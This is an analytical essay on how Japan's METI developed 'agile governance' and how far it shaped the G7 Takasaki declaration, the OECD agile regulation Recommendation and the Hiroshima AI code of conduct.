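# METI's agile AI governance and its influence on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process and the OECD

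## What Japan means by agile governance

Agile governance is an approach to regulating fast-moving technology that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) developed in three reports between 2020 and 2022. Governments, companies and other parties first set goals. They then work with the people affected to repeatedly evaluate and revise the rules and controls for reaching those goals. In 2023, when Japan chaired the G7, the group agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7's approach clearly resembles METI's, but resemblance is weak evidence of influence, and other bodies were working on AI rules at the same time.

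The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Its leaders and ministers issue political statements, which are not legally binding. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, does research for governments and writes standards with them, including a Recommendation on AI adopted in May 2019. METI is Japan's industry ministry. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which oversees telecommunications, also worked on AI. It ran its own expert conference and published draft guidelines for AI research in July 2017 and guidelines for using AI in August 2019. MIC credits a G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu, Japan, in April 2016 with starting active discussion of AI at the G7 and the OECD.

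Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer, was a deputy director at METI and a lead author of its papers on agile governance, according to his biography at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. He is now a research professor at Kyoto University, chief executive of a company called Smart Governance and a non-resident fellow at CSIS, which published his February 2023 paper on Japan's approach and its G7 presidency. Much of the case for METI's influence therefore comes from someone who helped design METI's approach. The case may still be right, but this is a reason to check it against other records.

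### The problem METI wanted to solve

In 2019 METI set up a group of lawyers, economists, engineers and business people to study "Society 5.0", the government's name for a future Japan that ties digital systems tightly to the physical world. In the group's first report, METI (2020) described the usual model of regulation, in which a legislature writes detailed rules, a regulator checks on companies at intervals, and agencies or courts punish violations. METI thought this model had worked reasonably well while society changed slowly, people collected the data and made the decisions, and most activity stayed inside one country.

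AI makes all of those conditions harder to meet. Companies may switch to a new technique before a rule about the old one takes effect. Sensors collect more data than inspectors can read, and when a machine-learning system causes harm, it can be hard to say who was at fault. Companies also know far more than the government about what their software does. Noriyuki Yanagawa, the University of Tokyo economist who chaired the group, added in his preface that Japan is slow to revise its laws, possibly because lawmakers are so anxious to avoid mistakes.

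METI's group proposed that laws state the value to protect, such as safety or privacy, and leave the method open. Companies, officials and users would then write non-binding guidelines on how to protect it, and review them often against evidence. The group wanted to avoid having to choose between removing rules to help innovation, which leaves new risks uncontrolled, and adding rules for every new risk, which hinders innovation.

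Companies would also have to "comply and explain", that is, meet the goal and explain publicly how they did it. The phrase adapts "comply or explain", the rule in Japan's code for listed companies, which lets a company depart from a principle if it gives reasons. METI had found the results of that rule disappointing. In a survey cited in METI's 2022 report, half the responding companies said they were considering complying as far as possible rather than explaining, and 28% said they complied only formally. These figures are a reason to be cautious about how much voluntary disclosure can achieve.

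### The cycle and its two loops

The second report, published in July 2021, gave the model its name. In it METI set out a cycle that any governing body can run, whether it is a ministry or a single company:

1. Analyse the conditions and the risks that arise from them.
2. Set goals.
3. Design a system to meet the goals, including the technology, the organisation and its internal rules.
4. Operate the system, monitor it, and tell the people it may affect about its goals, risks and results.
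5. Evaluate whether the system has met the goals.
6. Revise what has fallen short.

The steps form two loops. In the inner loop, a body that misses its goals goes back to step 3 and redesigns. METI acknowledged that this is the "plan-do-check-act" routine of ordinary business management. In the outer loop, the body goes back to step 1 and asks whether markets, laws, technology or public attitudes have changed so much that the goals need revising.

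METI's model allows even the goals to change, which may sound alarming if they include basic rights, but METI explained in 2022 that the layers change at different speeds. Constitutional values develop slowly, through long deliberation, while quick revisions happen at the lower layers, where people apply those values to a specific service. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, had made the same point in an October 2021 conversation with the Japanese team, which SayIt published. Tang thought METI's diagram made the loops look too similar in length, and that the inner loop should repeat daily or even hourly, while setting the larger goals takes "generational thinking".

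In the same conversation, Habuka said the model also changes government's role from sole author of the rules to facilitator of rulemaking and provider of basic infrastructure and standards. Companies become designers of rules, and citizens participate by telling companies and officials what they value. Somebody still has to decide which risks go to regulators and which to companies, a task METI calls "governance of governance". The 2022 report says detailed rules may still be right for very dangerous facilities such as nuclear power plants.

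### A hiring tool goes round the cycle

Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants. METI noted in 2020 that algorithms used in job hunting may disadvantage people because of race or religion. Its *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1* (2022), which are not legally binding, turn the agile governance cycle into "action targets" for companies, and the retailer could use them as a guide.

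The company would begin by listing what the tool might do well and badly, looking up incidents with similar systems, finding out what applicants think of machine ranking, and judging whether its staff know enough to run the tool. It might then decide not to use the tool at all. If it goes ahead, it would consider setting a goal, such as ensuring that the ranking does not disadvantage applicants because of their sex. A company that sets no goal because it expects little harm should be ready to explain why.

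The next step is what METI calls gap analysis, in which people from outside the project help compare the tool with the goal. Under the guidelines, a gap is a starting point for improvement and not, by itself, a reason to stop. The retailer tells applicants that it uses AI, gives them someone to contact, and perhaps offers a way to apply that avoids the software. The retailer and the vendor agree on who will answer questions about how the ranking works.

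After some months, staff who neither designed nor run the tool check the results. They find that it gives lower scores to people with career gaps, most of whom are women. The retailer has the vendor change the model and tests it again, which completes one turn of the inner loop. Later, applicants begin writing their applications with chatbots, and those with better chatbots start to rank higher. The software still meets the original goal, but that goal no longer covers everything the retailer means by a fair chance. Management completes a turn of the outer loop by going back to the analysis of conditions and adding a new goal.

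The retailer judges itself at nearly every step. It sets the goal and decides how large a gap it can accept, and the guidelines alone impose no penalty for skipping the exercise.

### Where the law comes in

METI saw this weakness, and its general model backs the voluntary part with a good deal of law. The 2022 report criticised existing liability rules for punishing the breach of specific duties, which makes it safest for a company to follow the letter of the regulations and do no further risk management.

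As a replacement, METI sketched a form of strict liability, under which a company would answer for an accident even if no one proved it was careless. If the risk was foreseeable, the company would pay compensation and hand over information. If the risk was unforeseeable, the company would cooperate with investigators and promise improvements, and prosecutors would hold off on charges. A company that refused to cooperate would face heavy fines and could lose its certification. Insurance and public compensation would protect victims and keep companies from becoming too cautious. Officials and experts had discussed the same incentive to cooperate at a February 2021 session of the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), where Habuka presented the model. JDLA's *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #9* (2021) records that participants wanted sanctions that make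 covering up a problem riskier than disclosing it.

Some of this approach already existed in Japanese law. Plants that handle high-pressure gas must in principle shut down every year for a safety inspection, but since 2017 a plant with advanced sensors and risk management can qualify to run for up to eight years without stopping. Under an act on digital platforms that came into effect in 2021, the large platforms it covers must disclose their trading terms and submit a self-assessment. The METI minister reviews the self-assessment and publishes an evaluation. Both laws are binding but leave companies some choice in how to comply, so agile governance can include binding rules as well as guidance.

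### What METI concluded for AI

For AI, though, METI chose mostly guidance. In METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (9 July 2021), a separate expert group chaired by Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo judged legally binding requirements for AI systems across all sectors "unnecessary at the moment". The group said Japan should, outside some specific areas, rely mainly on soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and standards that carry no legal penalty of their own. Regulators of cars and health care, in its view, should keep making rules for their own fields. It also said any future mandatory rule should target a use and not a technique, since using facial recognition to unlock a phone is quite different from using it to scan crowds through street cameras.

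The group argued for guidelines because members of one industry body had tried to turn broad AI principles into in-house rules and found that they needed guidance to connect the two. Companies also feared that even a voluntary text would become a compulsory checklist, so the group advised against uniform requirements.

Its argument against binding rules is weaker. The group based that conclusion on industry opinion and the hope that a government handbook would improve consumers' understanding of AI. Companies have a stake in whether the law binds them, although many of those the group cited accepted, at least in theory, some regulation of high-risk uses. The group itself also quoted a European survey in which 43% of consumers felt they got too little information about AI.

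In 2021, METI's AI policy adopted the flexible part of agile governance but put off most of the measures meant to give companies a reason to take part. METI acknowledged that companies might not have enough incentive to use a voluntary guideline, and suggested as one remedy extra points in government procurement for those that respect AI principles. It thought the government's monitoring might be limited to surveying how widely companies used the guideline. It left civil liability for harm from AI for further discussion.

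METI and MIC have revised their joint AI Guidelines for Business about once a year. They issued the guidelines in April 2024 and revised them in March 2025 (Ichikawa, 2025). *我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver.1.1*, an entry in the OECD's database of national policies, dates Version 1.2 to 31 March 2026.

### Objections from inside the study group

Some of the sharpest criticism of the concept came from METI's own advisers. On 28 December 2022 the study group met online to discuss the outline of its next report and a draft statement of principles for the coming G7 presidency. The minutes, METI's *Society5.0 における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第 18 回 議事録* (2022), do not name the speakers in the discussion.

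One participant doubted that wide participation was compatible with speed, since consulting everybody takes time. A model that aims for both has to specify which takes priority. The reply was that the two do trade off, and that the draft probably paid too little attention to timing. Another participant later asked whether the model meant hearing as many views as possible beforehand or giving people who had missed the discussion a proper way to object afterwards. The minutes record no answer.

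A second worry was that all the parties might appear to take part as equals while most of them quietly deferred to one very strong member. The reply was that the drafters recognised the problem but had not yet dealt with it adequately, and that courts should be able to step in when the process of writing a standard or certification scheme had been improper. A participant then questioned whether courts could do this, since judges need something concrete to rule on and "agile governance" and "due process" are abstract ideas.

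The most serious objection was that the model's main selling point, rules that can change quickly, can also catch people by surprise. One participant argued that people plan around rules, and that changing the rules too often upsets those plans. Due process has traditionally protected people from such surprises, so a body that revises its rules owes them notice and an explanation, and perhaps compensation if the change leaves them worse off. The reply again distinguished between layers of rules. Constitutions and important statutes should change slowly, while experts can revise guidelines and software quickly, within limits, provided that the right parties have a say. I think that is a reasonable answer for statutes, but it helps less with guidelines, which METI wants to change fastest and companies read most closely.

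The group was also uneasy about strict liability. Several participants warned that companies would read it as tighter regulation, and one suggested the softer label "strict liability with exemption conditions". Another thought it was too early to say that Japan should adopt it at all, and wanted the counterarguments included as well. Eighteen months after METI put off the question of AI liability, its advisers still had not agreed on how firmly to recommend strict liability.

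## The case that METI carried its approach into the G7

A series of documents connects a METI meeting in December 2022 to a paragraph that G7 ministers adopted in April 2023. Between the two, Habuka published an argument that Japan's approach could suit the whole G7.

### Habuka's argument before the summit

Habuka made his case in *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7*, which CSIS published on 14 February 2023, about ten weeks before the G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki. He divided Japan's rules into two kinds. Regulation "on" AI manages its risks, a category in which he includes guidelines and standards as well as laws. Regulation "for" AI changes older laws that hinder its use. Japanese credit card companies, for example, once had to set credit limits with a statutory formula based on income, family structure and other factors. Since an amendment in 2020,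 certified companies can use data and AI instead. A government commission was also reviewing about 5,000 rules that required, for example, written documents, on-site inspections or full-time staff on the premises.

Habuka was promoting Japan's approach as well as describing it, and presented Japan as a country that wanted more AI in use, "rather than suppressing it out of overestimated risks". Among other things, G7 governments disagreed about whether anyone had overestimated the risks.

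Habuka sorted the G7 governments into two groups. France, Germany, Italy and Canada favoured comprehensive legislation with significant penalties. The EU's draft AI Act would cover the first three, and Canada had proposed an AI law of its own. Japan and the United Kingdom preferred non-binding guidance, with binding rules in some sectors. Habuka placed the United States with Japan for the moment, but thought it might join the other group if Congress passed a bill on algorithmic accountability.

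His main claim was that the two groups' requirements were much alike apart from their legal force. Both pursued the goals in the OECD's AI principles, such as transparency, fairness and safety. Both also wanted the companies behind at least some high-risk systems to inform the people affected, assess the impact and keep records. Even the draft laws left the details open, including how to explain an algorithm in plain language and how to evaluate risks that are hard to quantify. Companies in every G7 country would therefore face the same practical questions, and governments could work on the answers together without first agreeing whether to pass a law.

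That is a good argument about what a joint G7 text could contain. It is less helpful on whether companies would follow the text, because the first group thought it needed legal force. The similarity was also easier to find in early 2023 than it would be later, since Habuka was comparing guidelines with laws whose details nobody had yet written.

He suggested three steps:

1. Countries share AI incidents and good practice, so that rules respond to actual harms and not to abstract fears.
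2. They develop common standards, which would clarify the law in the first group and give companies in the second a benchmark.
3. They let a certification or impact assessment required in one country count in another. Habuka called this interoperability, and thought it too early to discuss the specifics.

The EU and the United States had already begun some of this work without Japan, publishing a joint roadmap on AI standards and risk management in December 2022. Habuka conceded that his steps might look like "the typical pattern" of international cooperation, so later G7 work along the same lines would be weak evidence that anyone had followed him. His more specific argument, which he tied to agile governance, was that governments could not do the job alone and would have to keep evaluating and updating both the guidance and the division of labour between guidance and law.

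Habuka wrote that Japan's approach "may have considerable influence" on the G7. This is a forecast, so evidence of any actual influence must come from other sources.

### METI's plan for an agreement among ministers

By then Habuka had helped draft a text for METI's own G7 project. According to METI's minutes, ministry official Yusuke Iino explained the plan at the 28 December 2022 meeting where advisers raised the objections described above. A group of experts and others from outside government would make recommendations on digital transformation, including agile governance. The final aim was an agreement at a G7 ministerial meeting. A taskforce of experts from G7 countries would discuss the text, starting from a draft by Habuka and the World Economic Forum.

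Iino also explained that METI did not want to make the proposal alone because one that came up from the private sector, with many parties involved from the start, would have more legitimacy and better content than one from government. This is consistent with METI's own model, but METI had settled on the subject, the forum and the starting draft before the taskforce met. Habuka told the advisers that the draft condensed their own study group's discussions over the previous three years into principles.

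The people and organisations involved were also close to METI. METI's 2020 report names Habuka as its project lead. The World Economic Forum worked through its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan, which METI co-founded in 2018. The centre's first head, Chizuru Suga, came from METI and later returned to the civil service.

The World Economic Forum's *Five Years of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan* (2023) gives the centre's own account. In July 2022, its staff and colleagues abroad launched a team "with the mission of shaping the G7 agenda". At Davos in January 2023, two Japanese ministers announced that they would hold official G7 events with the centre. The centre then served as secretariat of the taskforce, which began work in March. As an anniversary brochure, this source may overstate the centre's successes, but the METI minutes provide some outside support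 because they record an official describing the plan four months before its outcome was known.

### What the taskforce proposed

In April 2023, about a month after it started, the taskforce published its "Governance Principles for a Society Based on Cyber-Physical Systems". A cyber-physical system collects data, processes it with algorithms in real time and applies the result to the physical world, as a self-driving car does. The principles cover such systems in general, not AI in particular.

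The taskforce started from the idea of "architectural power", the power gained by designing the physical or digital space in which others have to act. A road barrier or a line of code can stop someone as effectively as a law. The taskforce expected that these systems would soon be practically impossible to avoid, and it concluded that the rule of law should apply to architectural power whether a government or a company holds it. Code and algorithms would then need legitimate reasons, just as laws do.

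The taskforce's way of getting there was due process. Whoever builds or runs a system should evaluate its effects, take feedback from the people concerned and keep the system up to date. This is METI's agile cycle in the language of constitutional law. The taskforce added a framework to support it:

- Companies and public bodies follow the process voluntarily and in good faith.
- Experts and digital tools help citizens understand systems that are otherwise too technical for them to discuss.
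- Regulators keep adapting their rules, in line with an OECD Recommendation of 2021.
- Assurance schemes cover individual systems, the organisations that control them and, possibly, the way systems interact.
- Sanctions and liability rules give companies a reason to take part.
- People wrongly left out of decisions about a system that significantly affects them can seek a legal remedy.

The last provision partly addresses the METI adviser's question about what would happen to people who missed the discussion. Strict liability, which had worried several advisers, remained only as one of three options. The other two were to keep fault-based liability but shift the burden of proof, and to let prosecutors defer charges against companies that cooperate.

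The text had changed since December. Habuka's outline had included a heading on establishing a global rule of law and another that covered insurance. The published principles have neither heading, and their international provisions only call for governments to consider policies and cooperation that could produce an interoperable framework. The taskforce's members therefore did more than sign what METI's circle had written, though they may have improved the draft or simply trimmed it to what seven governments might accept.

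### From the summit to the declaration

On 28 April 2023, the day before the ministers' meeting, METI and the World Economic Forum held a Digital Transformation Summit in Gunma, Takasaki's prefecture, as an official event of the G7 meeting. The taskforce presented its recommendations there, and the guests included Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission, an Italian deputy minister and the OECD's deputy secretary-general. METI's minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, also attended, and at the ministers' meeting he put forward "innovation friendly governance" as one of four topics for debate. He said that Japan would hold discussions in view of the taskforce's proposal.

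The result is in the Takasaki declaration, the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) of 30 April, where the ministers "acknowledge the need for agile, more distributed and multi-stakeholder governance and legal frameworks". They also acknowledge the need for "a possible common approach", based on the taskforce's input.

The rest of the ministers' sentence is stronger evidence than the word "agile", because many organisations were calling for flexible rules in 2023. The taskforce had written of "a more agile and distributed governance system" and had built its principles around the rule of law and due process. The ministers used the same ideas in much the same words, and named the taskforce. Three of the first four headings in Habuka's December outline had also been about due process. There is very good evidence that METI got its ideas into at least this paragraph of the G7 text.

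METI's effort produced a fairly modest result. Elsewhere in the same declaration, the ministers "endorse" five things, each with its own annex: a new arrangement for cross-border data flows, a vision for future networks, and action plans on secure infrastructure, the open internet and tools for trustworthy AI. They did not endorse agile governance or give it an annex. Acknowledging the need for a possible common approach does not commit a government to adopting one. The paragraph on agile governance is also in the section on emerging technologies, not the separate section on AI.

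METI described the outcome more boldly in *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma Held* (2023), saying that participants "agreed with" innovation-friendly governance, which it equated with "five principles of agile governance". METI listed these as the rule of law, appropriate procedures, democracy, respect for human rights and the use of opportunities for innovation.

All five items come from the sentence in which the ministers acknowledged the need for agile frameworks. But the ministers gave the first four as general principles that such frameworks should put into practice, and the fifth as something to harness in the process, rather than presenting all five as principles of agile governance. A government's support for democracy and human rights is also weak evidence of what it thinks of METI's model, since every G7 member would have endorsed both anyway.

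The other accounts from the Japanese side were more restrained. MIC's *Results of G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023) does not list five principles. It includes only "utilising innovation friendly governance (agile governance)", under emerging technologies and separate from the AI item. That wording is still a little stronger than acknowledging a need. The World Economic Forum was proud of the result but mostly wrote, accurately, that ministers had "acknowledged" agile governance.

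### The earlier work at the OECD

Japan had been promoting similar ideas abroad since 2019, and G7 governments had already accepted some of them in other forums. If Japan was the source of that earlier work, its influence began before the Takasaki meeting. Otherwise, METI was partly repeating to its G7 partners what they had already agreed.

At a meeting in Japan in June 2019, ministers from the G20, a larger group of major economies than the G7, declared that governance "needs to be not only innovation-friendly but also innovative itself". METI set up its study group in response, according to an extract from its 2021 report in The Living Library's *Governance Innovation ver.2*. In January 2020 the OECD held a conference in Paris on agile regulatory frameworks with METI's support. One of its aims was "to inform future OECD work" (OECD, 2020), and it had sessions on regulating by outcome,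 on experiments and on liability in an AI-driven world, all subjects that METI's group was studying. Japan released a first report on governance innovation at the conference, as the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *I&J Referenced in Government of Japan Report on Governance Innovation* (2020) noted.

One product of the work that followed was Agile Nations, a network for cooperation on rulemaking between Canada, Denmark, Italy, Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The OECD's *Agile Nations* (2020) traces the agreement to the organisation's cooperation with the World Economic Forum since the Paris conference. The seven governments signed a charter on 25 November 2020, with METI signing for Japan, and announced it on 9 December. They undertook to consult widely, focus on outcomes rather than process, consider guidance and industry standards, let companies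 test innovations, and step in when rules were not working. These commitments were voluntary, and any member could give other policies priority.

Canada and Italy, both in Habuka's hard-law group, signed this charter, which supports his view that the two groups could cooperate. It also means that a government could commit to agile rulemaking and still want a binding AI law, so a G7 statement in favour of agility did not settle whether AI laws should be binding, the question that most divided the members.

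Japan was an active member of Agile Nations but did not lead its creation. The UK government's *Agile Nations* (2022) credits the United Kingdom with championing the network and leading its first term. Japan led a working group on a guidebook to agile governance, based on METI's August 2022 report. Iino told METI's advisers that the report had been received quite favourably and that some comments had urged spreading the idea. This is METI's own account of the reception, but the working group did give METI a channel to three other G7 governments before Japan's presidency began.

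The OECD made a more formal contribution on 6 October 2021, when ministers meeting as its Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021). It advises governments to assess their rules in more flexible and repeated cycles, involve the public early, focus on outcomes, allow supervised experiments and cooperate across borders. It also advises them to use non-binding approaches, either instead of other rules or alongside them, provided they can monitor the results. The accompanying *Practical Guidance on Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* describes a shift from the old habit of "regulate and forget" to "adapt and learn".

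This is very close to METI's cycle. The one large difference is that METI wanted companies to run the cycle as well, while the OECD was advising governments on how to regulate and kept their usual tools, such as impact assessments and inspections.

There is little sign that Japan supplied the Recommendation's content. OECD's *Draft Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021), a note from the Secretary-General, gives a detailed drafting history without crediting any single country. Staff presented a concept note to the Regulatory Policy Committee, a body of national delegates, in November 2019, and the delegates asked for a set of principles. They received an outline a year later, discussed a first version in April 2021 and approved the text on 20 July, after consulting other committees and outside groups. A steering group drawn from the committee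 and a network of economic regulators oversaw the work.

*Unpacking the OECD Recommendation on Agile Regulatory Governance* (2021), an outside analysis from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, a university research centre, is consistent with this. It attributes the text to delegates from those two bodies and finds no entirely new concepts in it. The advice drew on long-standing tools, and others were also working on the subject. The World Economic Forum's council on agile governance published a toolkit in 2020, and Italy took up agile regulation with the OECD's support while chairing the G20 in 2021.

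The dates also count against the idea that the OECD simply adopted METI's approach. The delegates asked for principles two months before the conference that METI supported. The OECD was using "agile" for regulation by January 2020, while METI gave its own model that name only in July 2021, the month the committee approved its text. METI (2022) did not claim credit for the Recommendation, and wrote that global discussion of agile governance began to grow "around the same time" as its own reports came out. Japan's documented contribution was to help put the subject on the agenda through the G20 statement and the Paris conference. Its delegates may have done more inside the committee, but the published history does not show which country suggested what.

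In 2023 the ideas came back from the OECD. The taskforce whose first draft came from Habuka and the World Economic Forum took its description of agile regulation from the OECD Recommendation. Every G7 country belongs to the OECD, so the ministers in Takasaki were reading a term that their governments had approved eighteen months earlier. That probably made METI's text easier to accept. It also means METI can claim less of the declaration as its own, mainly the emphasis on distributed governance and due process, and the decision to raise the subject.

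## What the Hiroshima code says and where its content came from

The G7's main work on AI in 2023 began at the leaders' summit in Hiroshima, three weeks after the Takasaki meeting. The leaders told ministers to set up a working group, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and to discuss generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) by the end of the year. Their list of possible topics, which the Irish broadcaster RTÉ quoted on 20 May, included governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use.

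The G7 ministers had proposed the same topics in the AI section of their Takasaki declaration. The Hiroshima AI Process therefore grew out of that section, not the paragraph on agile governance, which was in the section on emerging technologies.

In CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, published on 6 June 2023, Habuka wrote that the summit had left a strong impression of unity. He saw AI joining national security and energy as areas where G7 countries needed a close alliance around values such as democracy and human rights. He also thought the arrival of models such as GPT-4 had made it crucial to discuss how to use and govern AI responsibly.

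But according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the leaders also wanted work on AI standards to be "respectful of legally binding frameworks" and accepted that countries would use different policy instruments. This meant the EU could keep its planned AI law and Japan could keep its guidelines. Habuka wrote less than three weeks after the process began, before it had produced any principles or code, so his commentary is evidence of goodwill among the members but not of whose ideas they would adopt.

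### From the summit to the December framework

In July and August, OECD staff compiled G7 members' answers to a questionnaire into a report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which helped structure the talks. The members' main concerns included disinformation, intellectual property, privacy and safety.

The G7 ministers' statement of 7 September 2023 contains ten draft principles for developers of advanced AI. The ministers also promised to keep considering copyright and data protection, which became the subject of an eleventh principle. The European Commission then surveyed interested parties on a draft containing all eleven, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*.

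On 30 October, less than eight weeks after the ten-principle draft, the leaders welcomed the final principles and the code of conduct in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). They told ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year, and the ministers endorsed it on 1 December. MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023) gives its four parts:

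- the OECD's report on generative AI
- the guiding principles
- the code of conduct
- joint projects, such as a "Global Challenge" to find and test ways of countering disinformation

The G7 published two versions of the principles, so some sources list 11 and others 12. The October version has 11 principles for organisations that develop advanced AI. Ministers attached the second version, which is for all AI actors, to the G7's statement of 1 December 2023. It applies those 11 where relevant and adds a twelfth, on improving people's digital literacy and sharing information about new risks. The code has 11 actions, one for each principle in the October version.

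### What the code asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* takes each principle as a heading and adds advice on how to follow it. Universities and public bodies may endorse it as well as companies. The actions fall into five groups:

- Developers find and reduce risks throughout a system's life (action 1), and watch for flaws, incidents and misuse after release (2).
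- They publish what a system can and cannot do (3), and share information about risks and incidents (4).
- They adopt and disclose policies for managing risk (5), and protect their systems from attack and theft (6).
- They help users recognise AI-generated content (7), and take care over training data, personal data and intellectual property (11).
- They give priority to safety research (8) and to problems such as climate change and health (9), and support international technical standards (10).

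Action 1 is the most detailed. Developers should use both internal and independent external tests at several stages, particularly before release, and keep records that make datasets and decisions traceable. The G7 lists risks they should consider, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also covers bias, threats to democracy, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

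Under action 3, developers should publish a report on every significant new release. It should describe the safety evaluations, the limits on what the system is suitable for, and its effects on matters such as privacy and fairness. It should also include the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. Action 6 includes keeping a model's weights, the numbers set during training, in a secure environment that few people can enter, and running a programme to detect insider threats.

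Action 11 is much softer. The G7 only "encourages" developers to manage data quality and safeguard privacy and copyright, although it adds that they should obey the law. Even the firmer actions leave a lot to the developer's discretion, often with the words "as appropriate". The preamble rules out developing or deploying AI in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, but the G7 does not specify how to measure them.

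### The ministry in charge

MIC, not METI, led Japan's work on the process. It hosted the September meeting, according to MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), and its minister, Junji Suzuki, chaired the AI discussion on 1 December. METI was one of three joint hosts that day. According to METI's *G7 Digital & Tech Ministers' Meeting Held* (2023), its minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, spoke about balancing innovation with discipline, making national AI frameworks interoperable, and the guidelines for business that METI was writing with MIC. METI's summary of his remarks does not mention agile governance.

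Yoichi Iida, a MIC official, chaired the working group that negotiated the principles and the code. According to his Asia Tech x Singapore speaker profile, *Yoichi Iida*, he had chaired the G7's working group on information technology in 2016 and the G20 task force that agreed in 2019 on AI principles drawing on the OECD's. Later in 2019 he became chair of the OECD's committee on digital economy policy. CSIS's *In Conversation with Yoichi Iida* (2024) credits the G7 digital working group he led in 2023 with driving the launch of the Hiroshima process.

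MIC brought AI to the G7 before METI had a theory of agile governance. When Japan held the G7 presidency in 2016, the internal affairs minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed eight principles for AI developers, ranging from privacy and transparency to keeping AI systems under control. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, writes that these principles laid the foundation for later G7 and OECD talks and that the OECD AI Principles of 2019 reflected them.

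The ministers in Takasaki took a similar view in the AI section of their declaration. They credited the G7's 2016 discussion with helping lead to the OECD AI Principles and reaffirmed their commitment to AI based on those principles. They wanted AI policies to be "risk-based and forward-looking" and suited to the context in which people use the technology. METI would have agreed with these positions, but the ministers could have arrived at them without its model.

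This is strong evidence against METI having steered the process, but evidence for another kind of Japanese influence. The ministries' roles also overlapped. Yoshinaga describes MIC as responsible for AI principles and METI for turning them into business practice, and by late 2023 the two were writing guidelines together. The paragraph on agile governance could also apply to AI, since AI is an emerging technology. A Japan News report carried by The Spokesman-Review described the five values in that paragraph as principles for "new technologies such as AI".

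### American and European sources

The code's wording is more informative about where its content came from than the official accounts of the process, which do not say who drafted it. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) says only that the EU and the other G7 members developed the principles jointly, and that these then served as the basis for the code.

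On 21 July 2023, seven American AI companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments, and each has a counterpart in actions 1 to 4 and 6 to 9 of the code. Much of the language is nearly identical. Both texts suggest "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses, and both note that hacking abilities may have useful defensive applications. Under both, AI-generated content should carry data that identifies the model or service but need not identify the user.

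One phrase seems to be left over from the White House text. Under action 1, the G7 asks "organizations making these commitments" to advance safety research, although a developer reading the code has not necessarily committed to anything. The White House text repeatedly uses "companies making this commitment", which makes sense there because the companies had agreed to it. The drafters very probably worked from that text, and they had time to, since the ten draft principles came out seven weeks later. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, by Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, also describes the code as building on the July commitments.

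The G7 added to what it borrowed. The American list has no equivalent of action 5, on risk management policies, or action 11, on data and intellectual property, and it only partly covers action 10, on technical standards. The G7 also added references to nuclear weapons, threats to democracy and the traceability of data. Copyright had been on the G7's own list of topics since the Takasaki meeting.

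Japan might have influenced the American text before it appeared. The White House fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists 20 governments US officials had consulted, including those of Japan and all the other G7 countries. The US wanted the commitments to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process. The fact sheet does not record what any government suggested.

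The EU had its own plans for a code. On 31 May, after a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission promised a draft within weeks and said it might include watermarking and external audits, according to The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023). The EU and US intended to propose the code jointly to G7 leaders, as Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* explained. Vestager wanted a voluntary code because, as she told reporters, the AI Act would have legal effects only in 2026 (Newman, *EU, US push for 'global AI code of conduct' by year-end*, 2023).

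Watermarking became part of action 7. The external audits became independent testing, which is less demanding because a developer can choose what to have tested. The code also refers to the "placement on the market" of AI systems, a phrase absent from the White House text but close to the Commission's description of the AI Act. The Commission called the finished texts consistent with the Act.

By 2024, influence also ran in the opposite direction, from the code to EU law. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* reports that, according to members of the European Parliament, the code directly inspired some sections of the AI Act. The claim comes from private conversations, and the Japanese government funded the report, but the politicians had little reason to flatter Japan about their own law.

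Habuka does not present the content as a Japanese invention either. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) write that the code "builds upon and aligns closely with existing policies across G7 members". This supports Habuka's February 2023 prediction that the members could agree on practical requirements despite their different laws, but it also makes those requirements weaker evidence of METI's influence.

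### Traces of agile governance

The word "agile" does not appear in the code, in the leaders' October statement, or in the ministers' statements of September and December. The closest wording is in the September statement, where the ministers called for an "iterative process" to build approaches that can adapt as technology and risks change.

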